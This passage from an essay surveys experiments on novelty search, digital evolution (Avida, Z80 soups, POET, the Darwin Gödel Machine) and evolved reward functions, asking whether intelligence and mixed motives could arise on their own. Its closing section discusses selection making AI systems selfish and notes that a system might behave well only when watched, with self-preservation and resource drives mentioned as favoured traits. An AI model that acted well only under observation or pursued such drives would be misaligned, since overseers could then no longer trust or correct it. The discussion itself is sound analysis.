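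The algorithm that evolved the networks already protected diversity by making structurally similar networks share their reward. It still failed when robots were rewarded for getting near the exit. So the robots had to differ in behavior, not only in network structure, and selection had to let low scorers survive.

Novelty search doesn't wander forever. A closed maze has only so many places to finish, and a huge number of different networks end up in the same ones. The easy places also run out. Once several robots have crashed into the nearest wall, a robot can reach somewhere new only if it avoids that wall, so the search for novelty ends up rewarding skill.

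The same thing happened with a simulated two-legged robot. At first, the robot could count as novel by falling over in a new way, but after a few kinds of fall, the only way to do something different was to stay upright for longer. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected for distance. The single best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, about twice the record for selection for distance.

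### What counts as different

Novelty search still needs a person to decide which differences matter. Suppose a machine has 20 switches and does something useful only when all of them are on. If changing any switch counts as a difference, there are about a million (2²⁰) different settings to search. If only the number of switches turned on matters, there are 21 possibilities, and a search for new numbers will soon reach 20.

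Lehman and Stanley tried several descriptions of a robot's behaviour in the hard maze. Recording 200 positions along the route instead of only the last one did no significant harm, which suggests that richer descriptions need not make the search hopeless. Grouping finishing positions into 16 large squares made the search about three times slower, but it still worked. Describing each robot by its distance from the exit did the most harm. Robots on opposite sides of the exit then looked the same, and novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

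The choice to measure differences by where the robot finishes therefore helped the search a good deal. In grade 2 of "spontaneous", where nobody selects for intelligence, no person would make that choice, so the world would have to separate useful differences from trivial ones.

Lehman and Stanley say there is no evidence that natural evolution explicitly searches for novelty, but they think it partly resembles a novelty search with a minimum requirement, surviving long enough to reproduce. An organism that meets the requirement in a new way often escapes competition. They also cite a controversial view, held by Gould and other biologists, that selection isn't the main reason complex organisms arose. On this view, a cell can't get much simpler and still reproduce, so lineages that drift can only become more complex.

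This only partly supports the view that intelligence will emerge by itself. Complexity could rise without anyone selecting for it, but that gives no reason to expect the complexity to take the form of a mind. Lehman and Stanley concede that novelty search could run in a maze forever, producing robots that finish in slightly different places, and that a human observer would not be impressed.

### Stepping stones in Avida

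The best-known evidence that stepping stones matter comes from Avida, the world of self-copying programs. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used it to study a logic function called EQU ("equals"), which compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, and a program must use it at least five times, in the right arrangement, to perform EQU. The shortest such program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions and no code for copying itself.

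Each population started with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program that could reproduce but couldn't perform any logic function. In the main experiment, nine functions earned extra processor time. The simplest doubled a program's speed, and EQU multiplied it by 32. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations.

Lenski and colleagues then rewarded only EQU. It evolved in none of 50 populations, although these tested an average of about 21 million programs each, compared with 12 million in the earlier experiment. A program that was most of the way to EQU ran no faster than one that hadn't started, so selection didn't favor partial progress.

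EQU could evolve without a reward for any particular simpler function. When the researchers removed the reward for one or two of these functions, in all 36 possible ways, EQU still evolved at least once under every arrangement, and in 124 of 360 populations overall (34%). With all the rewards in place, it evolved in 46% of populations, but the difference could be due to chance. This should somewhat reassure people who worry that the path to intelligence depended on one lucky step, though EQU is a very small step compared with language.

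Some of the routes to EQU also included mutations that lowered fitness. In one population that the researchers traced mutation by mutation, a change destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Only two programs carried this change. The next mutation in the line produced EQU, and when the researchers undid the harmful change, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation immediately before it. A search that kept only the best program at each step would have discarded these lineages.

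But the experiment is weaker evidence against a single goal than it first appears. All nine rewards multiply into one number, the program's speed, so every successful population was still selected on a single score. The score that failed gave no reward until the final goal was reached. The result therefore supports rewarding partial progress at least as much as it supports variety.

The researchers also chose functions that build on one another. Their reply to this criticism is that evolutionary theory requires complex features to grow out of simpler useful ones, and that their populations failed to evolve the complex ones when the simpler ones weren't useful. This is a good reply for biologists, but for machine intelligence the disputed question is whether each step on the way would be useful.

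### Thirty-two niches

A 2026 experiment separates partial credit from variety more cleanly. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues started from random bytes, as in BFF, but set the programs mathematical tasks. They didn't supply replication. Each run went like this:

1. The computer fills 32 separate grids with 2¹⁹ random programs in total (about 524,000), each 32 bytes long and written in the code of the Z80 processor. Each grid is a niche with its own polynomial to calculate. Eighteen are linear, such as 2*n*, ten are quadratic, such as *n*² + *n*, and four are cubic. The Z80 can't multiply, so the harder tasks need loops of repeated addition.
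2. In each round, every program has a 1 in 64 chance that one of its bytes changes at random.
3. The computer pairs a program with a partner. In 95% of cases the partner is a neighbour, and in the rest it is a random program from the whole population.
4. The computer tests the program on three numbers between 0 and 15. If it gets all three right, it interacts with its partner with a probability close to 1, less a small penalty for slowness. If it fails, the probability is 0.3.
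5. If they interact, the computer joins, runs and splits them as in BFF, with a limit of 512 instructions.

Passing the test therefore makes a program at most about three times as likely to interact, but it doesn't copy the program. A program that calculates perfectly but can't write itself over its partner will leave no descendants, and a program that can copy itself will eventually overwrite it.

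After a million rounds, the programs had usually evolved to do both. The table shows how well they did and what happened when the researchers changed the set-up. A niche counts as having solved its task when at least 10% of its programs give the right answer for all 16 inputs.

| Set-up | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 32 niches, 5% of partners from anywhere | Linear tasks in most runs, quadratic in about 50–60%, cubic in 3.8–7.0% |
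| 32 niches, no mixing | Linear tasks only |
| 32 niches, 50% of partners from anywhere | Fewer of the harder tasks |
| Whole population on one task | At most 15 of the simplest tasks |
| Whole population on one task, with partial credit | No significant improvement |
| 32 niches, 5% mixing, copying supplied by the computer | Quadratic tasks in over 96% of runs on average, cubic in 21.0–30.8% |

When the researchers set the whole population a single polynomial, it did much worse than the niches did, even though it had 32 times as many programs working on that polynomial as a single niche had. The programs in the niches could use pieces of code that had evolved for something else.

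Partial credit was very useful in Avida but didn't help here, probably because the researchers measured it by how close a program's answers were to the right ones. Suppose the task is *n*² + *n* and the input is 10, so the right answer is 110. A program that ignores its input and always answers 109 is off by 1. A program that computes 2*n* answers 20 and is off by 90, but it already reads its input and does some arithmetic with it. The first program scores better on this input, although it is the worse starting point. In Avida, partial credit went to functions whose code was useful for building EQU.

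Cicala and colleagues also gave the whole population a sequence of tasks, moving on as soon as any program solved the current one. A sequence that seemed natural, starting *n*, *n*², *n*³, did poorly on the harder polynomials, while one starting 2*n*, *n*² + *n*, 2*n*² + *n* did much better. They found the better sequence by tracing which solved niches had seeded the others over 2,000 runs. A series of fixed goals can therefore work if the order is right, but here people learned the order from a system that pursued all the goals at once.

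The tracing records which solved niche most recently sent code into a lineage, but that code may have had little to do with the eventual solution. The success of the second sequence is better evidence that the route was useful.

The earliest replicators needed all 32 of their bytes to copy themselves, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Later replicators needed only a few bytes, which left room for arithmetic. These compact replicators also took over when there were no tasks, because mutations damaged them less often, but they spread faster when programs were rewarded for solving tasks. The room for arithmetic was therefore largely a lucky side effect of selection for copying.

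Copying arose in this experiment without a designer, much as in grade 1 of "spontaneous", but people chose all 32 tasks and tested for them, which is grade 3. Programs did better at solving problems when the computer copied them than when replication was left to evolve. The tasks are also all of one kind, calculating polynomials. With 64 niches, the programs got as far as *n*⁶ + *n*² + *n*, which one of them calculated in 32 bytes by nested multiplication, as *n*(1 + *n*(1 + *n*⁴)). Once a population has solved every polynomial on the list, it has nothing further to do, because no program can add a task.

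### Walkers and coding agents

POET (the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley presented in 2019, let its list of tasks grow by breeding obstacle courses together with two-legged walkers. It altered existing courses to make new ones, kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard, and regularly tried each walker on the other courses in case it did better than the walker already paired with that course. On some of the resulting courses, walkers failed whether they trained on the course directly or on a series of steadily harder versions. A 2020 version added a more general test of whether a course was new, based on whether the existing walkers ranked in a different order on it. Within each course, though, training still aimed at a fixed score, and people had chosen walking as the problem.

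In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of an archive to programs that improve themselves. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Because such proofs are impossible in practice, Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead.

The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with software that lets it run commands and edit files. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive of agents. The agent reads the records of its test results, proposes a new feature for itself, and writes the code. If the modified agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

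The chance of picking an agent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. If the rule were exactly score divided by children, an agent scoring 40% with four children would have a weight of 10, and one scoring 20% with one child would have a weight of 20. The weaker agent would be twice as likely to be picked next. Every agent keeps some chance of being picked, so a neglected design can still lead to a better one much later.

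Over 80 steps, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of repair jobs on real Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The language model stayed the same, so the gains came from better tools and working methods.

Zhang and colleagues report that a version without the archive did worse, and conclude that open-ended exploration is essential for continued progress. But that version always built on the *latest* agent, so if one step made the agent worse, every later step had to start from the damaged one. The comparison shows that it helps to be able to go back to earlier agents. Testing whether variety helps would require comparing the archive with a version that always built on the *best* agent so far, which is what people usually mean by direct optimisation.

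Later systems have changed how the search picks parents and what the agents can edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses a measure based on clades, each made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose one agent scores 40% but none of its descendants gets past 41%, while another scores 30% and has descendants at 50%. Picking parents by their own scores favours the first agent, but picking them by clade favours the second. This is an attempt to count an agent's value as a stepping stone in its score, and if it works well, the contrast between variety and a fixed goal becomes less sharp. However, the measure can identify a stepping stone only after the agent has produced descendants, so the search still has to try some agents that look unpromising.

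The original Darwin Gödel Machine also depended on a fixed, hand-written procedure for generating improvements. *Hyperagents* (2026) notes that this procedure was specific to coding, which limited the system outside coding, and lets agents rewrite it. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), making the procedure editable has brought gains across different domains. Those gains come from letting agents change more of themselves, and they don't settle how much the archive contributes.

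### Where a fixed goal does better

The experiments in Lehman and Stanley's paper show that its closing advice, "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them," is too strong as a general rule. When they removed two of the outer walls from the hard maze, robots could drive off into empty space, where every direction led somewhere new. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and selection for finishing near the exit solved it in 2 of 100, so the advantage of novelty had almost vanished.

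An open-ended world is more like the maze without walls than the one with them. A program can be different in endlessly many ways, and most of them are useless. This is a serious problem for the hope that novelty alone would lead to intelligence, and it is why a minimum requirement such as survival could matter so much.

Aiming straight at a goal is far quicker than searching for variety when each improvement brings the goal closer. If the score in the 20-switch example were instead the number of switches in the right position, flipping each switch once and keeping the changes that raised the score would solve the problem in 20 tests. Trying new combinations for their own sake could take hundreds of thousands of tests. AlphaZero trained only to win, and it didn't get stuck at a level that people could beat. It played against itself, so its opponents improved as it did, and it faced steadily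 harder tests without anyone having to write them.

Novelty search also doesn't reward refining a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggest using it to find a rough answer, then improving that answer with an ordinary score. They cite Mouret's repetition of the maze experiment, in which novelty alone found solutions fastest but novelty combined with a score found more exact ones. They warn against concluding that novelty search is better than searching for a goal.

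Most of the successes here combined variety with a score. Avida's programs ran faster if they solved problems, and programs in the 32 niches met more partners if they did their arithmetic correctly. POET trained each walker to do well on its course, and the Darwin Gödel Machine prefers parents with high scores. In all of these, the score kept the search directed at the task, while variety prevented it from settling too early. These results make a fairly strong case for using variety as part of a search, at least on deceptive problems, but there is very little evidence that variety achieves much without any score.

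We don't know how deceptive the path to general intelligence is. The success of large language models suggests that part of it is less deceptive than Lehman and Stanley might have expected, unless the human writing that the models learn from had already made that part easier.

### Varied solutions and varied motives

None of these experiments varied the agents' own goals. Novelty search rewards new behaviour when it selects which robots reproduce, but this doesn't make the robots themselves curious. A robot it produces may drive the same route every time it is switched on. Lehman and Stanley compare their method with research on artificial curiosity, where an agent gets an intrinsic reward for novelty while it is learning, but their own robots had no such reward.

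The 32 niches come closer to answering the objection that intelligence needs mixed motives, because different parts of the population faced different demands, which resembles a mixture of motives spread across a population. But a program that calculates *n*² has no lasting tendency to seek out squares. It runs when the computer runs it, and some of these programs had evolved to halt as soon as they had the answer. The coding agents varied even less in this way, since they all used the same language model to do the same kind of job.

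A pure optimiser could also use everything that worked here. A company that cares only about profit can pay for twenty different prototypes, keep the failures, and return to one of them ten years later. Agents at an early stage of evolution can't plan this way, so something else would have to make them try different things. Different motives might do that, if hunger, fear and curiosity led agents in the same world to solve different problems.

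## Whether selection produces mixed motives, and whether they help

The objection is much weaker if selection produces varied motives by itself. Highly intelligent agents might still have to pass through a stage with several motives, but nobody would need to add them, so the need for this stage wouldn't prevent intelligence from arising by itself. The objection is more serious if selection tends to leave such motives out.

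### An inherited sense of good and bad

Ackley and Littman (1991) built an artificial world to study how learning and evolution affect each other. Its agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, walls, and trees to hide in. Each agent inherits two small neural networks:

- The action network turns what the agent senses into a move. The agent inherits its starting weights, and learning changes them during the agent's life.
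- The evaluation network turns the same senses into one number for how good the situation is. Its weights never change during the agent's life.

An agent becomes more likely to repeat a move in similar situations if the move raised this number, and less likely if the move lowered it. Suppose a nearby plant raises an agent's evaluation and a nearby carnivore lowers it. The agent will learn to approach plants and avoid carnivores. An agent that inherited the opposite weights would learn just as readily to approach carnivores, and would probably leave no offspring. Agents that happen to like plants eat more and reproduce more, so the liking spreads without anyone having to tell the agents that plants are good.

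This example has no fitness function, so it is grade 2 of "spontaneous". It also shows how one agent can have mixed motives while learning from a single reward, because its liking for plants and its fear of carnivores both affect that reward.

But the motives were partly planned. Ackley and Littman gave every agent an evaluation network, so selection only had to find what the agents should like. In nature, the evaluation mechanism had to evolve too. Batali and Grundy (1996) argued in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that it must evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

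The original experiment is hard to assess because Ackley and Littman reported few of their settings and no statistical tests. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world and ran each kind of population 4,000 times. A run ended when all the agents had died or after 2,000 steps.

| What the agents had | Average survival of the population, in steps |
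|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random moves | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

In the runs with learning but no evolution, agents inherited nothing from their parents, so their sense of good and bad was presumably random. They still did nearly as well as the agents that had both. The difference of 60 steps is unlikely to be due to chance, given the number of runs, but it is only 6%, and some of it may come from inheriting good starting moves rather than good motives. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of rules, evolution added 128 steps to what learning achieved alone.

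Selection may need more than 2,000 steps to find good weights, since evolution without learning did worse than random movement. So the rebuilt world is only weak evidence that evolved motives help much, but the original design shows how they could evolve without anyone choosing them.

### The best reward can differ from fitness

Even when an experimenter measures fitness exactly, it may not be the best thing for an agent to learn from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward an agent should be born with. To test a reward function *r*, they let an agent learn from it for a lifetime in a randomly chosen environment, then measured the fitness *F*(*h*) of its whole history *h*. The optimal reward is the one with the highest average fitness:

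*r*\* = argmax E[*F*(*h*)], taken over all the reward functions *r* that the agent could have.

The agent learns from *r* and never from *F*, much as a squirrel learns from hunger and not from its number of descendants.

In one experiment, an agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained one point of fitness for each time step it wasn't hungry. Drinking added none, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and it became thirsty again about ten steps after drinking, on average. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to every combination of hunger and thirst.

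The best reward function penalised thirst as well as hunger. A hungry agent got −0.01 if it wasn't thirsty and −0.05 if it was. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone penalised thirst. The size of the thirst penalty mattered, and 0.04 worked best. Some other reward functions kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but those agents did not eat often enough.

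Another experiment produced something like curiosity. The agent's food was inside two boxes, and it had to eat right after opening one, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function gave a higher reward for opening a box than for simply being hungry. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they could start eating as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for fitness had to start learning about boxes at that point.

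For motives inside one agent, these results support the weakest form of the objection, that mixed motives help. They are weaker evidence about selection, because Singh and colleagues found the best rewards by trying every candidate on a list. Selection could favour the same rewards if they arose and agents inherited them, but the experiment doesn't test how easily they would arise.

It matters that the search was not designed to look for curiosity. Designers often write a reward for novelty by hand, and *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) objects that this already decides how agents should spend their time. Agents rewarded for novelty may also abandon behaviour that helps them survive for something newer. In the boxes experiment, by contrast, opening boxes earned a reward only because it led to more food over a lifetime.

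The results also suggest that extra motives should stop mattering once an agent has enough time and an accurate picture of its world. Such an agent could want only food and still work out that it has to drink first. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis) argues that well-designed internal rewards can improve an agent's performance by compensating for its limited abilities. A more capable agent should therefore need fewer extra motives in the same world. Whether it needs fewer overall depends on how much harder its world becomes as it improves, since an arms race could keep every agent short of time and knowledge.

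### When selection produces concern for others

Thirst and curiosity helped the agents that had them. Concern for others is harder to evolve because its benefits go partly to rivals. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) tested whether selection would produce it in two five-player games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to remove waste from the water supply, which earns that player nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only if players leave some unpicked nearby, so greedy players ruin the orchard.

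Each agent's total reward was the apples it collected (minus any penalties) plus an intrinsic reward, which a small network computed from how well every player had done recently. In that calculation, an apple collected 27 steps earlier counted about half as much as a new one. The agents learned within each game, while selection acted on the weights of the reward networks over many games. Selection could therefore produce agents whose intrinsic reward rose when other players did well, fell, or stayed the same.

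| How selection worked | Result |
|---|---|
| No reward network | No reward in Cleanup, about 400 apples in Harvest |
| Separate reward networks, random partners | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| No reward network, cooperators meet cooperators | No better than the first case |
| Separate reward networks, cooperators meet cooperators | Very good in both games |
| One reward network shared by all five players, random partners | Very good in both games |

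With random partners, separate reward networks tended to evolve to reward selfish behavior. An agent that cleaned the water helped itself no more than the four rivals it was compared with in selection. Grouping cooperators together changed this, because they then mostly helped each other. But grouping didn't help agents without reward networks, so cooperation in this experiment required both a suitable motive and cooperative partners.

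The shared reward networks worked because the computer selected them by the total reward for all five players. It selected the move-choosing part of each agent by that agent's own reward. A reward network that made its players greedy lowered the total, so it tended not to be selected.

Selection produced concern for others only when the researchers arranged who met whom or what counted as success, so a useful motive won't always evolve even when agents could have it. Similar conditions can arise in nature without an experimenter, for example when relatives stay close together, and an artificial world could let offspring settle near their parents. These agents also knew exactly how well the others were doing, which would be hard to learn in a world where rivals could hide it.

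Together, the experiments suggest that agents can fairly easily evolve motives that benefit themselves once they have some way of learning from rewards. Social motives depend more on how the world is structured. So even if intelligence requires a mix of motives, it could still arise by itself in a world with the right structure.

### Varied motives across a population

Agents in a population could also have different motives. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) tested whether this makes agents behave more diversely. They trained populations of four agents on 1,000 different maps of another apple-harvesting game. Some agents had an intrinsic motive to keep the group's rewards close to a target distribution. The targets differed between agents in varied populations and were the same in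 uniform ones.

The researchers measured diversity by estimating how often two randomly chosen agents would pick different actions in the same situation. A score of 0 means all agents always do the same thing, and 1 means they never do. Populations with varied motives were significantly more diverse than those with no such motive. If varied motives made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 2,000 experiments (*p* = 4.9 × 10⁻⁴). Uniform motives made no detectable difference (*p* = 0.99).

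Diverse behavior does not by itself show ability, since agents can differ by making different mistakes. McKee and colleagues report that earlier work found benefits from varied motives in similar games, but their own tests of performance varied population size instead. Larger populations behaved more diversely in all four games, but performance improved in only two, a cooking game for two partners and a team game of capture the flag. It did not change in a traffic game or in the apple-harvesting game, the game they had used to test varied motives.

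The improvement could be large. In capture the flag, agents trained in a population of one had a skill rating of 751, compared with 1,145 for those trained in a population of 16. On the Elo scale used in chess, a side with that advantage should win about nine matches in ten.

However, all the agents in those larger populations had the same kind of reward. They differed because they started from different random networks and had different experiences. This is good evidence that varied opponents and partners can help, but it counts against the idea that the variety has to come from varied motives. The tests also used maps the agents had already trained on, so they don't show that diversity helped with new kinds of problem.

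### A population of rewards

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, describe a system that evolves the rewards themselves. Each member of its population consists of a reward program, which scores what an agent does, and a policy, which is an agent trained to get a high score from that program. A run starts with three or four such pairs and repeats these steps:

1. The system trains a new policy for each new reward program. Older policies stay as they are.
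2. It tests every policy under every reward program. With 15 pairs, that makes 225 combinations.
3. A pair survives only if its policy scores higher on its own reward than any other policy does, and higher than an agent that acts at random.
4. A language model called the Planner looks at the test results and the population's diversity. It decides how many new rewards to create, chooses up to three parents for each, and describes what should change.
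5. Another language model, the Mutator, turns each description into a working program.

Suppose one policy learned to run and another to crawl. If the runner scores higher than the crawler under the crawling reward, the crawling reward and the crawler both disappear. A reward that is too hard to learn from also tends to disappear, because the policy trained on it will do no better than chance.

Bolouri and colleagues measured diversity by comparing how policies scored across all the rewards. The distance between two lists of scores *a* and *b* is 1 − (*a* · *b*)/(|*a*||*b*|). If one policy scores (1, 0) on two rewards and another scores (0, 1), their distance is 1. If they score (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), their distance is 0.2, because each does fairly well on the other's best reward. The population's diversity is the average distance over all pairs.

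They tested the system on a card-handling task and three simulated bodies: a pole balanced on a cart, a one-legged hopper, and a running machine called Cheetah. They compared it with two simpler versions, one that left out the Planner and altered surviving rewards directly, and one that wrote each new reward without using any parents. Final diversity averaged 0.38 for the full system, 0.22 without the Planner, and 0.16 without parents. In the Cheetah world, the full system produced policies that ran backwards, crawled close to the ground, or jumped on the spot.

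These ratios are less informative than they look, because the researchers measured each method's diversity with the rewards that method had produced. Ten card tasks that they had fixed before evolution began gave a better comparison. They took 15 policies from each final population, froze them, and trained a new controller to choose among them. They compared this controller with an agent trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 attempts.

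After 10,000 attempts, the controller using the full system's policies won 62% of the comparisons, while those using the other two libraries won 53% and 47%. With ten tasks and three runs, there were probably only 30 comparisons for each method. The advantage is therefore only a few wins, about 18.5 against 16 and 14, counting ties as half. The training budget also leaves out the work of evolving the policies, which is worthwhile only if the same library serves many tasks.

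The result still supports one version of the case for variety, that learning to satisfy many rewards can produce skills that are useful for earning other rewards. But the controller had only one reward per task. It benefited from the varied objectives used to train the library without having varied motives, as supporters of a pure optimiser would expect. Bolouri and colleagues also changed only the training rewards and did not test whether any policy had acquired a lasting motive.

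One card-handling run shows how selection can remove variety. A policy trained on an arithmetic task also did well at several other tasks and displaced the specialists. The population recovered only after the Planner and Mutator, which are language models, wrote new rewards with different patterns.

The variety the system produced also depended heavily on the language model. In the card-handling task, the strongest of three Gemini models gave a final diversity of 0.80, 62% and 110% higher than the other two. These models learned from human writing, so much of the variety may have come from people. The experiments were small, with three runs per method in most tests and no task much harder than controlling a simple body or arranging cards. Neither this work nor that of McKee and colleagues shows a gain in general intelligence.

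### Several motives in one agent

Mixed motives within one agent might help because single motives tend to fail in predictable ways. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) reviews several intrinsic rewards and how agents can exploit them.

An agent rewarded for surprise may keep watching random noise, because it can never predict what comes next. One rewarded for gaining information could roll a die forever, because each roll gives it log₂ 6 (about 2.6) bits.

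A reward for control, usually called empowerment, avoids the noise problem but can keep an agent from exploring. It measures how much the agent's choice of action determines what happens next. If each of four moves reliably leads to a different place, the agent has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of control. A toy with eight buttons that each do something different gives it 3 bits, so the agent may stay by the toy and never explore.

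An agent rewarded for learning distinct skills can cheat too. It might divide a circular room into wedges and, for each "skill", take one small step into a different wedge. Adding a reward for reaching places far from where it has been would make it walk further.

Belikov argues that such rewards can sometimes correct each other's failures. But he points out that even a good combination does not guarantee open-endedness, because an agent may master everything its rewards can distinguish and then repeat it. New challenges would have to keep coming from another source, such as constantly changing rivals.

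He also proposes an experiment that could show how far a single motive can replace a mix. Agents in a world of predators and prey would have a limited store of energy, and their movements would become weaker and less predictable as it ran down. Food would restore energy but bring no reward. An agent that valued only control would still have a reason to eat, and to leave a toy before its energy ran out, because a hungry body is harder to control.

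If agents with this one motive learned to keep themselves fed, that would show that a separate hunger motive isn't necessary in that world. If they starved beside the toy while agents with several motives survived, the mix would have helped. Belikov has proposed these tests but has not reported any results. He suggests a version in which energy doesn't affect movement, which would help to show whether agents were chasing prey for the energy or because moving prey is interesting.

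### Which motives depend on being human

Even if a mix of motives is necessary, the human mix is only one example. Something like hunger, fear and curiosity would be useful to almost any agent that has to look after itself, because it needs to get what keeps it running, avoid damage, and learn what it can do in its surroundings.

Other motives depend on how humans live. People crave salt because their bodies need it, but a program has no such need. Attachment to parents protects children who are helpless for years, but a program's offspring may have no childhood if they receive a copy of its knowledge. Sexual desire is useless to a replicator that reproduces without a partner.

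Curiosity, at least, is probably not specifically human. Belikov cites experiments in which bumblebees, with about a million neurons, rolled small balls around without any external reward. He also describes *Portia*, a spider that hunts other spiders and reportedly learns by trial and error to catch kinds it has never met. Insects and spiders live very differently from us, so something like play or flexible problem-solving doesn't depend on a human body or family. But these examples show only that such motives occur at modest levels of ability, not what science or language requires.

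The experiments with evolved rewards suggest that useful motives depend on the world. In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, the best reward penalised thirst because a thirsty agent could not eat. If thirst didn't prevent eating, the same penalty would waste the agent's time. Wang and colleagues found that useful social motives also differed between their two games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other players' success rewarding. In Harvest, they seemed to need a more complicated reaction, which the researchers thought might keep others from taking too many apples. If two simple games favour different social motives, there is little reason to expect every world that produces intelligence to favour human ones.

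Testing the idea properly would require evolving agents in many worlds. In some, agents would have parents and long childhoods. In others, they would live in groups without families, or live alone and inherit what their parents had learned. Researchers could give every agent an evaluation network, as Ackley and Littman did, and let selection set its weights. They would then test the agents on problems none of their ancestors had met.

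Highly intelligent agents from worlds without families or groups would refute the claim that the mix of motives has to resemble ours. If many attempts produced intelligence only in worlds with long childhoods and close relationships, the claim would look much more plausible. Motives that evolved in every successful world would be the best candidates for general requirements for high intelligence.

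The researchers could also remove one motive from the agents' evaluation networks late in a run. If newborn agents without it still learned to solve new problems, the motive might have been necessary for intelligence to evolve but not afterwards. To test whether it was necessary at all, they could remove it from the first generation onward in another set of runs. No artificial world has produced agents intelligent enough for either test to settle the question for human-level ability.

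### Selfish machines and tame ones

Hendrycks and Boudry also disagree about which motives selection favours. Hendrycks expects it to make AI systems selfish, while Boudry compares them to domesticated dogs. In 2023, Hendrycks used "selfish" to describe a system that behaves in ways that help it spread at the expense of others, even if it doesn't care about itself as a person does. Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that selection by people need not favour such behaviour.

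Wang and colleagues' experiment shows how both could be right under different conditions. When agents met at random and each was selected for its own success, their reward networks tended to become selfish. When the researchers instead selected a shared reward network for the whole group's success, the agents cooperated. A developer who keeps only the systems that serve their users well does something similar.

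The comparison with breeding has limits, though. Breeders can select only for traits they notice, so an AI system that behaved well only when watched would seem tame. Developers also compete with each other. If a less cautious firm wins customers by releasing whatever performs best, the market may favour traits that no individual developer wanted. Both points support Hendrycks's argument, but how strongly depends on how well people can inspect their systems and how far competition limits their choices.

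Machines that arose by themselves would have no breeder, so Hendrycks's prediction fits them better. But it doesn't imply that their motives would resemble ours. Self-preservation and a drive to acquire resources would help almost any replicator, but human motives also include friendship, shame and love of children. Some of these might evolve among machines that lived in stable groups, and others might have no equivalent in machines.

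Domestication could make AI systems' motives more like human ones, since people may prefer systems that seem loyal or considerate. But people would have selected for those motives, so their presence would be poor evidence that intelligence requires them.
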